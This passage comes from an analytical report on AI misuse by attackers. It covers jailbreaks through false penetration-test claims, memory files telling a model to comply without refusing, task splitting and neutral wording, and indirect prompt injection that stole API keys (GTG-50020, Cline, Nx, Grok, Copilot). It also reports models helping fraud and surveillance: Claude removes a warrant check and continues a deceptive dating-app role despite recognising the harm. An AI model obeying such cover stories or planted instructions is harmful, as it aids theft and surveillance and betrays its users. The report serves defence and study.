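Then the operator claimed that Tubely had once had about 50 million users. The model concluded that the recipients were Tubely users, that the subject lines were accurate and that "the ethical question evaporates". The lists carried the names of other companies and products, and the model suggested that Tubely's staff had chosen those names for batches of exported data. The operator had never offered that explanation.

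Even if Tubely once had 50 million users, that didn't answer the objection, because it would not show that the people on these lists were among them. Elsewhere the operator had described the lists as separate audiences, including 20 million BigBasket shoppers. The model was also managing the operator's server, so it could probably have looked for evidence of where the records came from before dropping the objection.

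Talos also found old forum posts and blogs saying that Tubely asked new users for their email passwords and then sent invitations to everyone in their address books. Some of the 50 million "people in Tubely" may therefore never have agreed to be contacted.

This was in effect a false claim of authorisation, though the operator may not have thought of it as a jailbreak. The harm is uncertain. The operator sent real messages, but Gmail limited their delivery because they failed an authentication check. The model later drafted a mobile game campaign that exploited a political rivalry in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu and included unsupported claims about how many people were taking part. Talos couldn't confirm that anyone sent the campaign's messages.

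### Permission saved in memory

The Russian-speaking fraud operator didn't have to repeat the claim of permission because the model had saved it. Some coding agents keep notes in a memory file and load it at the start of every session, so a false claim in that file affects each new conversation.

Trend Micro's *One Man, One AI, One Fake Persona* describes how such a file developed in what appears to be the same case, since the instructions the two companies report are almost identical. The man told Gemini that he was an authorised penetration tester, and Gemini saved this as a fact. In later conversations he got it to add an instruction to carry out requests without refusing, giving warnings or asking about his intentions. The notes Talos recovered also include a statement that all targets have been approved in advance.

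He mainly wanted money. He ran a Telegram channel with about 17,000 subscribers, where he posed as a patriotic American veteran to attract believers in the QAnon conspiracy theory. He asked Gemini how much he could earn by driving up the price of a cryptocurrency and then selling it to his followers, and Gemini didn't object. Trend Micro found that he had broken into 29 website administrator accounts and at least one company, and had emptied at least one victim's cryptocurrency wallets. The cryptocurrency he launched produced no meaningful returns.

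*Six Minutes to Compromise*, Trend Micro's follow-up report, shows that Gemini's guardrails were still partly working, though the company had initially described them as completely off. Trend Micro examined 200 session logs from March and April 2026, when the man was also using Gemini to control eight computers in a dental clinic. In one session he asked for self-spreading malware, and Gemini refused, even for a test system.

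When he couldn't get around a refusal, he moved on to something else. Sometimes Gemini refused to do a task but suggested how he could do it by hand, which slowed him down but may not have prevented anything. A count of refusals would not distinguish these cases from the ones where he gave up.

Writing in Russian may also have helped him evade the safeguards, as Trend Micro thinks. Neither report compares Gemini's answers to the same requests in Russian and English, so the logs can't be used to separate the effect of the language from that of the memory file.

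### Task splitting and neutral wording

The most elaborate example of task splitting in Talos's study is Hephaestus, a framework that can run an intrusion from start to finish without human help. Its operators divided the work among more than a dozen agents, each with a narrow role, and wrote 15 sets of instructions for different stages. They didn't give any agent the whole objective, much as GTG-1002 had given separate copies of Claude small technical jobs. The operators used Hephaestus in several successful intrusions, mainly in Southeast Asia.

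The operators also described each step in neutral terms rather than as part of an attack. Talos's overview credits this wording with avoiding refusals, but its description of the case calls task splitting the core technique. Since the operators used both, the evidence doesn't show how much each contributed.

Talos found little or no sign that any model had refused a request. But it notes that an attacker can run this kind of framework on uncensored models, which have no guardrails. We don't know which models Hephaestus used in each intrusion, so we can't assume that its design prevented refusals.

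Attackers can split tasks without building anything so complex. Axios reports that some opened a new session partway through a job, so the model had less of the earlier conversation from which to detect misuse. In a separate investigation, OpenAI found that a Russian-speaking operator asked ChatGPT for components of malicious software because the model had refused direct requests for the finished product. The refusals worked as intended on each request, but the operator still got useful code. OpenAI could recognise the operator's purpose by looking across several accounts.

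### When models refused

The model firmly resisted the denial-of-service operator only after it had delivered working tools. It started objecting as the operator asked for changes, probably because a large number of devices were connecting. The operator insisted that the devices were virtual machines (simulated computers) and that the traffic was only a test, but the model kept objecting.

Talos treats this as a failure of the guardrails, which is fair, since the tools already existed. The refusals still had some value, because the operator couldn't maintain the code alone and had to argue with the model over each repair. Talos thought the operator could start selling attacks if the model complied, but it doesn't report any.

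Other models asked for proof of permission before they began. When the inexperienced bug hunter wanted to test a company's systems, the model replied that doing so without authorisation would be a crime, and asked for a link to the bug bounty programme or a written description of what the tester was allowed to do. In another conversation, a model agreed to confirm flaws by reading data but refused to change or delete anything on a live system, with or without a bounty, which limits the damage even if the claim of permission is false.

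The models didn't apply such rules consistently. Sometimes the bug hunter only had to repeat that the work was for a bounty. A model asked the Brazilian tester for written authorisation before using an attack program on a live website, and declined to help with a fake form for collecting passwords. In other conversations with the tester, it accepted a claim of ownership without proof.

Genuine permission usually comes with limits. The researcher whom Talos judged to be legitimate told the model which systems it could test, which it had to leave alone and which kinds of flaw didn't count. The model cooperated and produced more than 40 findings. An honest tester could easily provide such details if asked, but a criminal could invent them. The Mexican intruder overcame Claude's doubts with a document that didn't show the intruder had permission.

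The Spanish-speaking operator gave an agent the persona of a criminal hacker and asked it to find flaws in small applications that run inside Telegram. The agent's first model resisted despite the persona. After spending a long time trying to persuade it, the operator switched to an uncensored model, which did the work without objection. In at least one case, the agent copied a database with details of more than 1,300 users and several hundred cryptocurrency wallets. It also prepared a withdrawal, but Talos doesn't say whether any money left the application.

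This case qualifies Check Point's finding that criminals get more from commercial models. A commercial model may be more capable, but an uncensored one was good enough for these targets. The refusals delayed the operator but didn't prevent the attack. Refusals might be more effective against an attacker who can't run another model, or whose target requires a more capable one.

In a separate set of logs, the attacker rarely ran into a formal block. OALABS Research's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* covers more than 1,000 sessions from a compromised server and describes breaches of at least 14 companies. Claude Opus 4.5 produced nine policy blocks and OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex produced one. The attacker presented the work as an authorised red-team exercise, in which an organisation has people attack it to test its defences. After a block, the attacker used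 milder wording and stressed the authorisation more. As with Hephaestus, it isn't clear which change mattered more.

The jailbreak's success rate can't be calculated from ten blocks in 1,000 sessions, because a session can contain many requests and a model can decline one without a formal policy block. The total may also include some of the developer's own sessions, which were still in the Claude installation when the attacker stole it. OALABS gives "more than 1,000" as both the number of sessions it collected and the number of attacker sessions.

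Most of the blocks came when the attacker asked how to make money from stolen data, according to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies*. An honest red team has no reason to sell its client's data, so the request contradicted the cover story. But the attacker already had the data by then, and eventually got a list of options that included extortion by rephrasing the request. The logs don't show whether the attacker made any money.

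### Who leaves logs behind

All these collections exist because attackers made mistakes. Rapid7's *Operation ASTERIX* draws on prompts from a fraud operation's exposed web directory, and Unit 42 could study another attacker because an AI agent had accidentally made its own files public. The attacker in the OALABS case ran the agents on somebody else's server and asked Claude to edit a CV that included the attacker's full name.

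People this careless may also put less thought into their prompts, so the lack of sophisticated encoding could partly reflect who gets caught. But Talos also recovered files from skilled operators, so carelessness isn't limited to beginners. Simple claims worked often enough that even skilled attackers may have had little reason to try anything harder.

The logs probably also overrepresent success, because someone who gives up after a model refuses their first request has no new malware or stolen data for researchers to find. Talos doesn't report how many requests the models accepted or refused, so its statement that they complied "most of the time" can't be used as an attack success rate.

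Talos also found that beginners who got a model's help could produce working tools but struggled to improve them, while experts built far more capable systems. The same false claim may therefore lead to much more harm when an expert makes it.

Even with the logs, Talos often couldn't tell whether people were working for a client or had invented one to persuade the model. Nick Biasini, a senior technical leader at Talos, told Axios he had hoped for more protection but models were "in a tough spot", since they have to support people who do this work for a living. In IT Brew's *What's the answer when LLMs aid cyber adversaries?*, he said it was hard to see how to help these professionals while keeping criminals out.

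One option is to block most security work whatever the stated purpose, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5. An editor's note in the OALABS Research report opposes stricter refusals because existing ones already obstruct legitimate work. Claude blocked some of OALABS's own requests while the company was building a program to analyse the attacker's logs. In a separate post, Cisco Talos advised defenders to measure how often models refuse their requests and to consider sending the refused ones to an unrestricted model on their own computers. The Spanish-speaking operator had found the same workaround.

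## What attackers wanted: 832 banned accounts and Anthropic's 2026 investigations

Recovered logs cover only attackers who left their files exposed, but a provider can look for misuse among all its customers. Anthropic published two such surveys in 2026. The June study by Guru and colleagues, which gave GTG-1002 the maximum risk score, tallies how 832 banned accounts used Claude. Anthropic's longer September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes individual operations, many of them unrelated to hacking.

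### How Anthropic classified the accounts

Anthropic banned the 832 accounts between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on cyber misuse. It found them through automated safeguards and staff investigations. The company banned other accounts during the year, but the study includes only those with enough detail to classify. It therefore probably overrepresents attackers who got a lot of help from Claude, compared with those who gave up after a few refusals.

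Guru and colleagues summarised each account's activity, picked out the attacker's actions and matched them to techniques in the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue. This produced 13,873 observations of 482 techniques. They gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the attacker's profile, the model's contribution to the requested harm, and the actual or potential impact.

Traditional risk formulas multiply such factors, so a zero for any one makes the whole score zero. Anthropic adds them, so someone who builds working malware still gets a substantial score when there is no known victim. The score helps identify which accounts deserve attention, but it does not measure the harm done or the chance that an attack would succeed.

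| What the account used Claude for | Accounts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Developing malware | 560 | 67.3% |
| Hiding code or files from security software | 538 | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a compromised computer | 465 | 55.9% |
| Weakening a victim's defences | 457 | 54.9% |
| Lateral movement (going from one computer in a network to others) | 54 | 6.5% |

Most accounts appear in several rows. The second row covers disguising malware from antivirus programs, which is different from encoding a request to get it past a model's filters.

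None of the five rows shows what the attackers wanted. ATT&CK records how attackers operate but not why, and thieves, spies and vandals can all use malware. The study also doesn't count how many accounts needed a jailbreak or how often Claude refused. Claude may have done some of the work, such as writing custom scripts, without any persuasion because it looked harmless.

Attackers mainly used Claude to prepare attacks, and few used it to move around inside a network. Those few averaged a risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Part of the difference may come from how the score is defined, since an attacker moving through a network can do more damage than one still writing tools.

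Attackers' technical skill was a poor guide to risk. Its correlation with the rest of the risk score was 0.28, so it accounts for only about 8% of the variation. Whether attackers used a chat window or a coding agent also mattered little, although 80% of them used Claude Code.

### Whether the attackers became more dangerous

The share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from about 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. It could explain the whole rise only if Anthropic's chance of catching a riskier account, relative to a low-risk one, had grown to about two and a half times what it was. That would be a large improvement in six months, but the study can't rule it out.

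What the attackers asked for changed too. Account discovery, in which an intruder lists the users on a system, rose by 8.9%, and automated data theft rose by 6.2%. Development of malware and other tools fell by 12%, and phishing fell by 8.6%. Attackers may have started using Claude more during break-ins and less beforehand, or Anthropic may just have become better at spotting live intrusions.

Next year's figures may be even harder to interpret. Anthropic is adjusting its detection systems to look for the techniques that go with high scores, so it should find more high-risk accounts even if attackers don't change their behavior.

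### The motives behind the hacking

The September report is better evidence of attackers' motives. It covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas: hacking, influence operations, surveillance, scams, biology, conventional weapons and distillation (training one model on another's output). The company chose the most notable and novel cases and warns that they "aren't typical misuse", so the number of cases in each area doesn't show how common that kind of misuse is.

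The attackers used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Apart from one distillation case, Anthropic found no misuse of Fable or Mythos in these investigations. Those two models' stronger safeguards and restricted access may explain this, but Anthropic may also have missed some misuse.

Some hackers wanted secrets, including a Russian-speaking group that stole material on military drones and read the email of diplomats and officials, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (2026) reports that the campaign "hit" more than 20 organisations, but Anthropic's figure includes some that the group had only scouted or planned to attack.

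Others wanted money. Criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a collective known for large data thefts, threatened to publish what they had taken unless the victims paid. One of them also claimed to have collected bug bounties from two companies that he or she had broken into and extorted.

A French-speaking activist with a political aim broke into at least 14 organisations connected with European politics, then combined the stolen records with older leaks in a search engine. Anyone who found the search engine on the dark web could look up people affiliated with the targeted movement by name. According to Anthropic, the spies, the criminals and the activist all used similar methods, so it is hard to infer motive from a catalogue of techniques.

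### What Claude refused, and what happened next

Anthropic reports refusals or blocked requests in every area except scams. The users often got at least part of what they wanted anyway.

| Area and case | What Claude or its safeguards stopped | How the users responded |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking: Iranian malware developer | Nine out of ten openly malicious requests | Split the work into ordinary-looking web-development tasks in smaller sessions |
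| Influence: Russian operation in the Central African Republic | Naming real people as militants so that the authorities would act against them | Switched to claims from anonymous sources |
| Influence: election platform aimed at Malaysia | Some work on a dossier that Claude had identified as political defamation | Negotiated milder wording |
| Surveillance: Chinese security analyst | A weekly report on suppressing unrest | Prompted again and got guidance naming ten private citizens to target |
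| Biology: platform for virus researchers | All requests for help with one grant application | Built a way to send such requests to other companies' models |
| Weapons: missile developers in Yemen | Many requests for guidance software | Hid the purpose and divided the work between sessions |
| Distillation: unnamed laboratory | Most of more than 12,000 attempts to extract Claude's reasoning | Reused the successful methods in a larger campaign |

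The Iranian case shows that a refusal rate alone can be a poor measure of whether attackers get what they want. Claude declined 90% of the developer's direct requests, but the developer had more success splitting the task into parts, and still obtained a program that recorded keystrokes, took screenshots and stole passwords.

### Influence operations

The nine influence operations served governments, political movements and paying clients. A French advertising agency used Claude to write for about 70 fake news sites and took different political sides for different audiences. A Turkish technology company built a system to manage about a thousand fake accounts and inflate view counts for chosen politicians. In Kenya, one person ordered political posts in batches of 50, using the same template they used for retail advertising.

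Most of this work probably needed no jailbreak. Rewriting an article or composing a slogan is an ordinary request, and the deception lies in who publishes the result and under what name. The operators put more effort into hiding themselves. Iranian propagandists registered with foreign phone numbers and disguised their location, and a man in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to avoid limits and detection.

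The content rarely reached many people. The French agency's sites carried at least 8,913 articles, written in some 20 languages, yet Anthropic saw little sign that readers took an interest in most of those it identified. The operations with the widest reach used radio stations and state media that already had an audience. Anthropic can see operators using Claude to write such material, but it has to rely on outside sources to learn what effect the text has after it leaves Claude.

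### Surveillance

The surveillance operations mostly served states, which wanted to identify dissidents, religious minorities and other people they regarded as threats. Some Chinese users gave Claude a persona prompt telling it to act as an analyst for their government, and others asked for software. Claude refused explicit requests from two Iranian units to profile people or write propaganda, but Anthropic admits that its safeguards let through many requests for surveillance tools.

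The largest system was in Mali, where one consultant used Claude to design a platform that monitored about 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. At the consultant's request, Claude removed a check that required a warrant before the system compiled a file on someone. Anthropic banned the account, but the ban did not affect the finished platform, which ran on the customer's own computers with other AI models.

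Claude seems to have made existing kinds of surveillance cheaper. Anthropic's Jacob Klein said that AI was not changing whom governments target, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) similarly judged that AI is unlikely to change hackers' goals fundamentally, but very likely to make them faster and more efficient.

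### Scams

Anthropic gives only one case of fraud. A Chinese app studio used Claude to play more than 4,700 characters on a network of dating apps, while advertising that the people on them were real. Customers paid to keep chatting. Over two weeks in April 2026, Claude produced about 2.36 million messages for at least 25,000 people.

The studio also hired real people for video calls, which made the apps more convincing. Claude stayed in character in nearly every conversation Anthropic sampled. In a few, Claude recognised the harm in its reasoning, including harm to customers who had disclosed a serious illness or acute distress, but it continued.

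Anthropic says the system prompt looked like one for an ordinary companion chatbot, and that no single conversation revealed the deception. This is only partly convincing, because the prompt also told the characters never to disclose that they were automated. A role-play app might innocently give the same instruction to preserve the fiction for customers who know they are talking to a machine, and Claude could not check whether these customers knew.

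### Biology and weapons

The five biological cases are the hardest to call misuse because they involve working scientists, and Anthropic doesn't claim that they intended harm. Anthropic is concerned that the same research can help people make vaccines or make a virus more dangerous, and that the scientists accessed Claude from countries where it isn't available. The Next Web reports that Klein called it "an incredibly nuanced situation".

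Safety classifiers worked best against research that could make viruses more dangerous. They blocked every request in the grant application that first alerted Anthropic. A researcher working on bird flu could get help only from Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two old models with weaker safeguards. Anthropic thinks this help was mostly clerical.

In the other three cases, the classifiers let most of the work through. Claude Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application on viruses related to smallpox in about an hour. The classifiers apparently allowed this because the project focused on weakening the virus. The other two cases each involved a researcher studying toxins. Anthropic had designed the classifiers mainly to keep novices away from known biological weapons, and toxin research can lead to painkillers and other medicines. Anthropic banned the accounts in both toxin cases for evading its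 regional restrictions, not for the research.

The report also describes six cases involving conventional weapons: three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. The group in Yemen used several copies of Claude as a small engineering team to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The group test-fired a rocket, which apparently failed, and within hours asked Claude to work out why. Anthropic has no evidence that the group produced a usable weapon, but the group had already built simulation tools that worked without Claude.

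Attackers used cover stories here too. A Chinese user who wanted a specification for an anti-torpedo system posed as a manufacturer in the American defence industry. A Russian buyer trying to evade European export controls asked Claude to find suppliers and draft requests for prices, which needed less of a disguise because it looked like routine purchasing work.

### Distillation

Distillation is often legitimate, but Anthropic forbids rivals from using Claude for it without permission. It accuses seven Chinese laboratories of doing so through fake accounts and intermediaries. The laboratories particularly wanted the reasoning Claude produces before it answers, which Anthropic normally hides or summarises.

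The September report describes jailbreaking most clearly in this area. Some laboratories instructed Claude to write out its reasoning, while others disguised the request as a different task, such as translation. One laboratory searched systematically for a weakness by trying more than 12,000 variations. Even a very low success rate was enough, because the laboratory needed only a few repeatable methods.

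Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba alone. The figure counts exchanges whether or not extraction succeeded, and it can't be compared with the 832 accounts because one automated campaign can send millions of requests.

Zhipu, another of the seven, first tried to extract Fable's cybersecurity abilities. It gave up and switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because its staff thought those models had weaker safeguards.

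Anthropic competes with these laboratories and has a commercial interest in stopping them. But OpenAI has also warned about distillation since early 2025, and Google published its own account of such attacks in 2026. The Next Web reports that US intelligence agencies have made similar accusations, which the Chinese government rejects.

### Stolen and resold access

Many of these operations depended on access that the users had stolen or bought from someone else. Anthropic describes a stolen API key as loot, computing power and cover. The French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, mixing the campaign's traffic with that of the keys' owners. An attacker linked to ShinyHunters used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

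Attackers can make a business of finding keys. Another ShinyHunters affiliate downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys that developers had left in the code. One group, GTG-50020, stole keys from an AI company. It also wanted a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, but never got it.

Resellers buy stolen keys and use each one until it stops working. Some also cheat their customers. One Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group offered cheap access to Claude, secretly supplied a different model, and stole the customers' Anthropic logins to sell to other resellers. Rapid7 found in its 2026 study of the criminal AI market that the least sophisticated buyers often still default to free tools and stolen access to legitimate services.

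With a stolen key, as in the Storm-2139 case, an attacker still faces the model's refusals but can keep trying to get around them without risking their own account. Some resellers make a jailbreak unnecessary. The platform for virus researchers, for example, checked before each release that it would send sensitive biology requests to a more permissive model instead of Claude. Claude wrote much of the code for this after the developer said its purpose was to reduce excessive refusals. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator returned within days.

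Like the intruder in the Mexican breach, some of these users switched between companies, which limits what any one provider can see. The dating-app studio used other companies' models to suggest replies and make pictures. Anthropic discovered the Kenyan influence operation only after OpenAI tipped it off about repeat offenders on OpenAI's platform. A survey by a single provider therefore leaves out attackers who moved elsewhere before the provider noticed them.

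### Open-weight models as a substitute

In November 2026 the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026) quotes the agency attributing the attacks' low cost to attack frameworks "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Developers built these frameworks for authorised security tests. The NCSC found that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses and good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen. The agency didn't say how many attackers used open models and how many used resold access.

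The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out that nobody can enforce monitoring, classifiers or bans on every copy of an open-weight model, so these models remove more obstacles than stolen keys do. Refusals may not have been the main obstacle for attackers. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that hackers could sometimes talk a closed model into helping, but the provider kept a record that might later expose their methods and targets. He thinks this risk discouraged many of them until Zhipu released GLM-5.2, which he describes as the first open-weight model widely accepted as capable of long, independent tasks. Anthropic argues that distillation can pass on a model's abilities without its safeguards, but it hasn't shown how much of GLM-5.2's skill came from Claude.

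Schneier concludes in *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* that companies' guardrails won't work in the long term because smaller, cheaper open models will give the same advice. How soon this happens depends on how far those models lag behind. Lawfare cites an evaluation in which the Chinese model Kimi 2.5 did well on structured cybersecurity tasks but was worse than leading closed models at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. That comparison is from early 2026, and newer versions of Kimi have come out since.

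For now, attackers still seem to think the best closed models are worth the effort of getting access. People in Anthropic's cases stole keys, invented identities and ran thousands of fake accounts to reach Claude when they could have downloaded another model for free. But this evidence is one-sided, since Anthropic can't see the attackers who downloaded one and never came back.

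## Planted instructions that made AI tools give up credentials

Attackers have stolen some API keys through indirect prompt injection. They planted instructions in material that the victims' own AI tools would read, and the tools followed them and disclosed the keys.

GTG-50020, the group that tried to reach an unreleased Claude model, used this method on an AI vendor. Anthropic describes the group as Russian-speaking and motivated by money. It used to break into hotel booking and financial technology platforms. It took about 26 gigabytes of data from one victim and wanted between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it.

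The vendor ran automated evaluations in a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate whatever is being tested. GTG-50020 injected instructions into the sandbox that caused it to expose its credentials, including the production keys that the vendor's live services used to access several providers' models. Isolation did little to protect the keys because they were inside the sandbox.

The group immediately switched from its own keys to the stolen ones and went on attacking the vendor and unrelated targets. It then attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, repeating the approach that had worked and adapting it slightly each time. Anthropic hasn't said how many of the thirty lost anything. The pace shows that the method took little effort to repeat, but only one success is confirmed and the success rate is unknown.

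GTG-50020 tried more than a dozen ways to get access to the unreleased model, and all failed. Anthropic says the group never got into the company's systems and all the keys came from customers. A customer's key normally gives access only to the models that customer is allowed to use, which may be why stealing more keys didn't help.

Several other attackers used prompt injection to extract production keys from AI wrapper services, which are products built on other companies' models. These services ran LiteLLM, a program that passes requests to models from many providers. One such service may hold keys for several providers, so a single success can be worth a lot to someone who resells access. Anthropic doesn't give the number of services or keys.

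### How an agent can be turned against its owner

An agent is vulnerable to this kind of theft if it reads text that outsiders can write, has access to secrets, and can send information out. Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta".

Suppose an assistant can summarise web pages and search its owner's email. An attacker publishes a page with a note asking any assistant that reads it to look up a password and send it to a certain address. If the assistant mistakes the note for a request from its owner, it finds the password and sends it. Conventional security software may not detect the theft, because the owner has allowed the assistant to take each of these steps.

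Removing any one of the three conditions prevents the theft. An agent with no secrets can still follow the planted note, but it has nothing to give away. Many agents, though, are useful because they combine all three. A coding agent, for example, often has to read other people's code, log in to services and use the internet.

### The Cline release

An attack in February 2026 showed that a planted instruction can affect people who never used the agent that read it. The developers of Cline, a coding agent, used a separate bot powered by Claude to sort the problem reports that anyone could file on Cline's GitHub page. On 9 February, the security researcher Adnan Khan published a way to attack Cline through this bot. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports that somebody else exploited the same flaw eight days later.

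The attacker reportedly put an instruction in the title of a report, and the bot carried it out. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* (2026) describes a second weakness, in the automation that builds Cline, that the attacker also had to exploit to get publishing credentials. The attacker then used a stolen token to release a version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw, a different AI agent.

The release stayed up for about eight hours. The figure in the title of *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026), from the grith.ai blog, comes from roughly 4,000 downloads. The number of machines may be lower, since one machine can download a package several times. Cline usually had around 90,000 downloads a week, or about 4,300 in eight hours, so 4,000 is roughly what normal traffic would produce.

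Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) notes that OpenClaw is a legitimate project and that the rest of the package matched the previous release. Cline found no evidence that user data had leaked. The known harm was therefore small, but the attacker could have used the same token to distribute malware.

### What the Nx malware got from AI tools

In August 2025 attackers used AI tools in a different way. Developers downloaded Nx, a set of tools for building software, 4.6 million times a week, according to *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools* (Gooding, Brown and van der Zee, 2025). An attacker stole a token for publishing Nx and released versions that contained malware. Kurmi (2025) reports that they stayed online for just over five hours.

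Most of the malware was ordinary code that collected passwords, tokens and other secrets. But it also searched the developer's computer for three AI tools: Claude, Google's Gemini and Amazon Q. If it found one, it started the tool in a mode that doesn't ask the user's permission for each action and told it to list files that might be worth stealing. The malware then tried to copy those files.

The attacker's code was already running on the machine and could give these tools instructions as if it were the user, so no one had to trick them into reading a planted document. The attack still belongs with the others because it used the victim's own AI tool, and the access that came with it, against the victim.

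Two security companies analysed the data that the malware had posted publicly on GitHub. Their samples and counting methods differed.

| | Wiz | GitGuardian |
|---|---|---|
| Victims with at least one of the AI tools | About 50% | 33% |
| How often the AI tool helped | Took files in under a quarter of cases | Wrote the requested list on 95 of 366 systems (26%) |
| Secrets exposed at first | More than 2,000 | 2,349, about half of them still valid |
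| Private code repositories later made public | More than 6,700 | 10,767 |
| Secrets in those repositories | Thousands of valid ones | 82,901, of which 11,168 were valid |

GitGuardian (2025) noted that some of the tools had explicitly declined to help collect credentials and suggested that many had refused, but refusals probably explain only a minority of the failures. Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* found that Claude refused in almost a quarter of interactions, Amazon Q (which uses Claude models) behaved similarly, and Gemini refused less often. If a quarter of GitGuardian's 366 systems had refused, refusals would account for about 92 of the 271 failures.

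Many of the other failures had mundane causes. Some tools had no credit left or weren't logged in properly. Gemini could read only the folder it was working in by default, which stopped almost a quarter of its interactions. In many other cases the tool searched only Nx's own folder, so the malware took 14 or 15 harmless files.

The attacker changed the prompt twice. The first version described the files to look for, the second added a false claim that the search was an authorised penetration test, and the third used a neutral persona that specialised in finding files. Wiz found that mentioning penetration testing led to refusals, although the same kind of claim had helped the intruder in the Mexican breach and many of the attackers in Talos's logs. It may have backfired here because a request to list files looks innocent until someone mentions hacking. Wiz doesn't give a refusal rate for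 each version, so we can't tell how large the effect was.

The AI tools contributed little to the total theft. Wiz found fewer than 100 distinct valid secrets in the roughly 20,000 files that the tools had helped the malware take, most of them for AI services and cloud platforms. GitGuardian counted more than 1,100 valid secrets in the first wave. The two samples aren't identical, but they suggest that AI tools found less than a tenth of the usable secrets. In the first prompt, the attackers had asked for files connected with cryptocurrency wallets, but Wiz saw no successful theft of cryptocurrency data.

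Ordinary code also made the second wave possible. The malware had collected a GitHub token from each victim whose secrets it posted, and on 28 August the attackers began using these tokens to make private repositories public. They exposed more than 700 belonging to one organisation. This exposure of private repositories was probably the most serious harm in the attack, and it didn't depend on whether an AI tool had complied.

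The Nx attack also seems to be the source of a widely repeated statistic. In February 2026 the security company CrowdStrike (2026) announced that attackers had injected malicious prompts into legitimate AI tools "at more than 90 organizations". CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026) states in its account of Nx that the company helped more than 90 customers whose systems were running the malicious code. The two figures very likely describe the same victims, so the first should not count as evidence of a separate wave of attacks. Running the code also does not mean that an AI tool on the system obeyed the malicious prompts.

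CrowdStrike was more cautious about prompts hidden in phishing emails to mislead AI filters rather than steal from them. ITPro's *CrowdStrike says AI is officially supercharging cyber attacks* quotes the security company's researchers as saying that such techniques "have not yet demonstrated consistent effectiveness at scale".

### Demonstrations on Grok and Copilot

News reports often discuss these attacks alongside flaws that researchers have demonstrated on their own accounts. A demonstration can establish that a theft is possible, but it has no victims and usually doesn't show how often the method would work. Two demonstrations received wide attention in August 2026.

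Adversa AI's *Zero-click Grok data theft* (2026) describes a web page that made Grok leak a user's data when the user asked it to summarize the page. Grok sent the researchers the user's name, approximate location, subscription level and prompts. The user didn't have to click anything and saw no warning. Adversa, which sells security for AI agents, used an encoding that Grok could read but input filters couldn't.

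Gridinsoft's *Grok Cryptographic Context Injection Could Leak Chat History* explains that the leak covered only the current conversation and required Grok to browse the web. It calls the finding "a controlled proof of concept, not a confirmed mass breach". The phrase "chat histories" in Adversa's title could suggest that past conversations were exposed too. A single conversation can still be very private, and the one in Adversa's demonstration contained health information.

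Adversa also used the technique on Gemini, but to jailbreak it rather than steal data. It got Gemini to describe how to build an incendiary weapon and to reveal its system prompt. By August the attack succeeded much less often on Gemini than it had in June, though Adversa didn't publish either rate.

The other August finding, CoSnitch, concerned Microsoft's Copilot. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026), the original account, says the flaw was in Copilot Personal, and United Nations University (2026) reports that the attack did not affect the business version. However, Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) and SC Media described the product as Microsoft 365 Copilot, which is the business version.

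If a user clicked a malicious link, CoSnitch could make Copilot search connected services such as email, online files and calendars, and send the results to an attacker. The user didn't have to do anything else, and closing the page immediately didn't stop the attack. In one test, Copilot retrieved an email that contained a password.

Varonis also found that a web page could plant instructions in Copilot's long-term memory when a user asked Copilot to summarize it. These instructions would affect every later conversation until the user deleted them, even after a password change. The Russian-speaking fraud operator had used Gemini's memory in a similar way, but on his own tool rather than on another person's, as CoSnitch did.

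Earlier in the year, Varonis had found a flaw in the business version, Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise. Taler (2026) reported in *SearchLeak* that an attacker could use Copilot to steal emails, meeting details and login codes. TechRadar adds that the flaw exposed files in OneDrive and SharePoint, Microsoft's file storage services. The attack also required one click from the victim.

Varonis has seen no evidence that anyone exploited CoSnitch, but an attack would have been hard to notice. The company says that the stolen data would have gone out in requests that looked like Copilot fetching ordinary web pages, and that changes to Copilot's memory would have left no log entry that security software would flag.

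Publishing a demonstration can also help attackers, as seems to have happened with the Cline attack, which came eight days after Khan's disclosure. Adversa withheld the working text of its attack on Grok for this reason. But it published the general method while the flaw was still unfixed so that other companies could watch for attempts.

### What the fixes achieved

Microsoft patched SearchLeak in June 2026 and CoSnitch on 18 August, about eight months after Varonis had reported CoSnitch. Adversa told xAI about the Grok flaw on 3 June. xAI acknowledged the report but gave no date for a fix. It didn't answer two further messages in August, and the attack still worked on 19 August. Adversa never reported the Gemini attack to Google, whose programme for reporting security flaws excludes jailbreaks. Gemini did become more resistant, but Adversa couldn't tell whether this was due to new filters,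 a new model or both.

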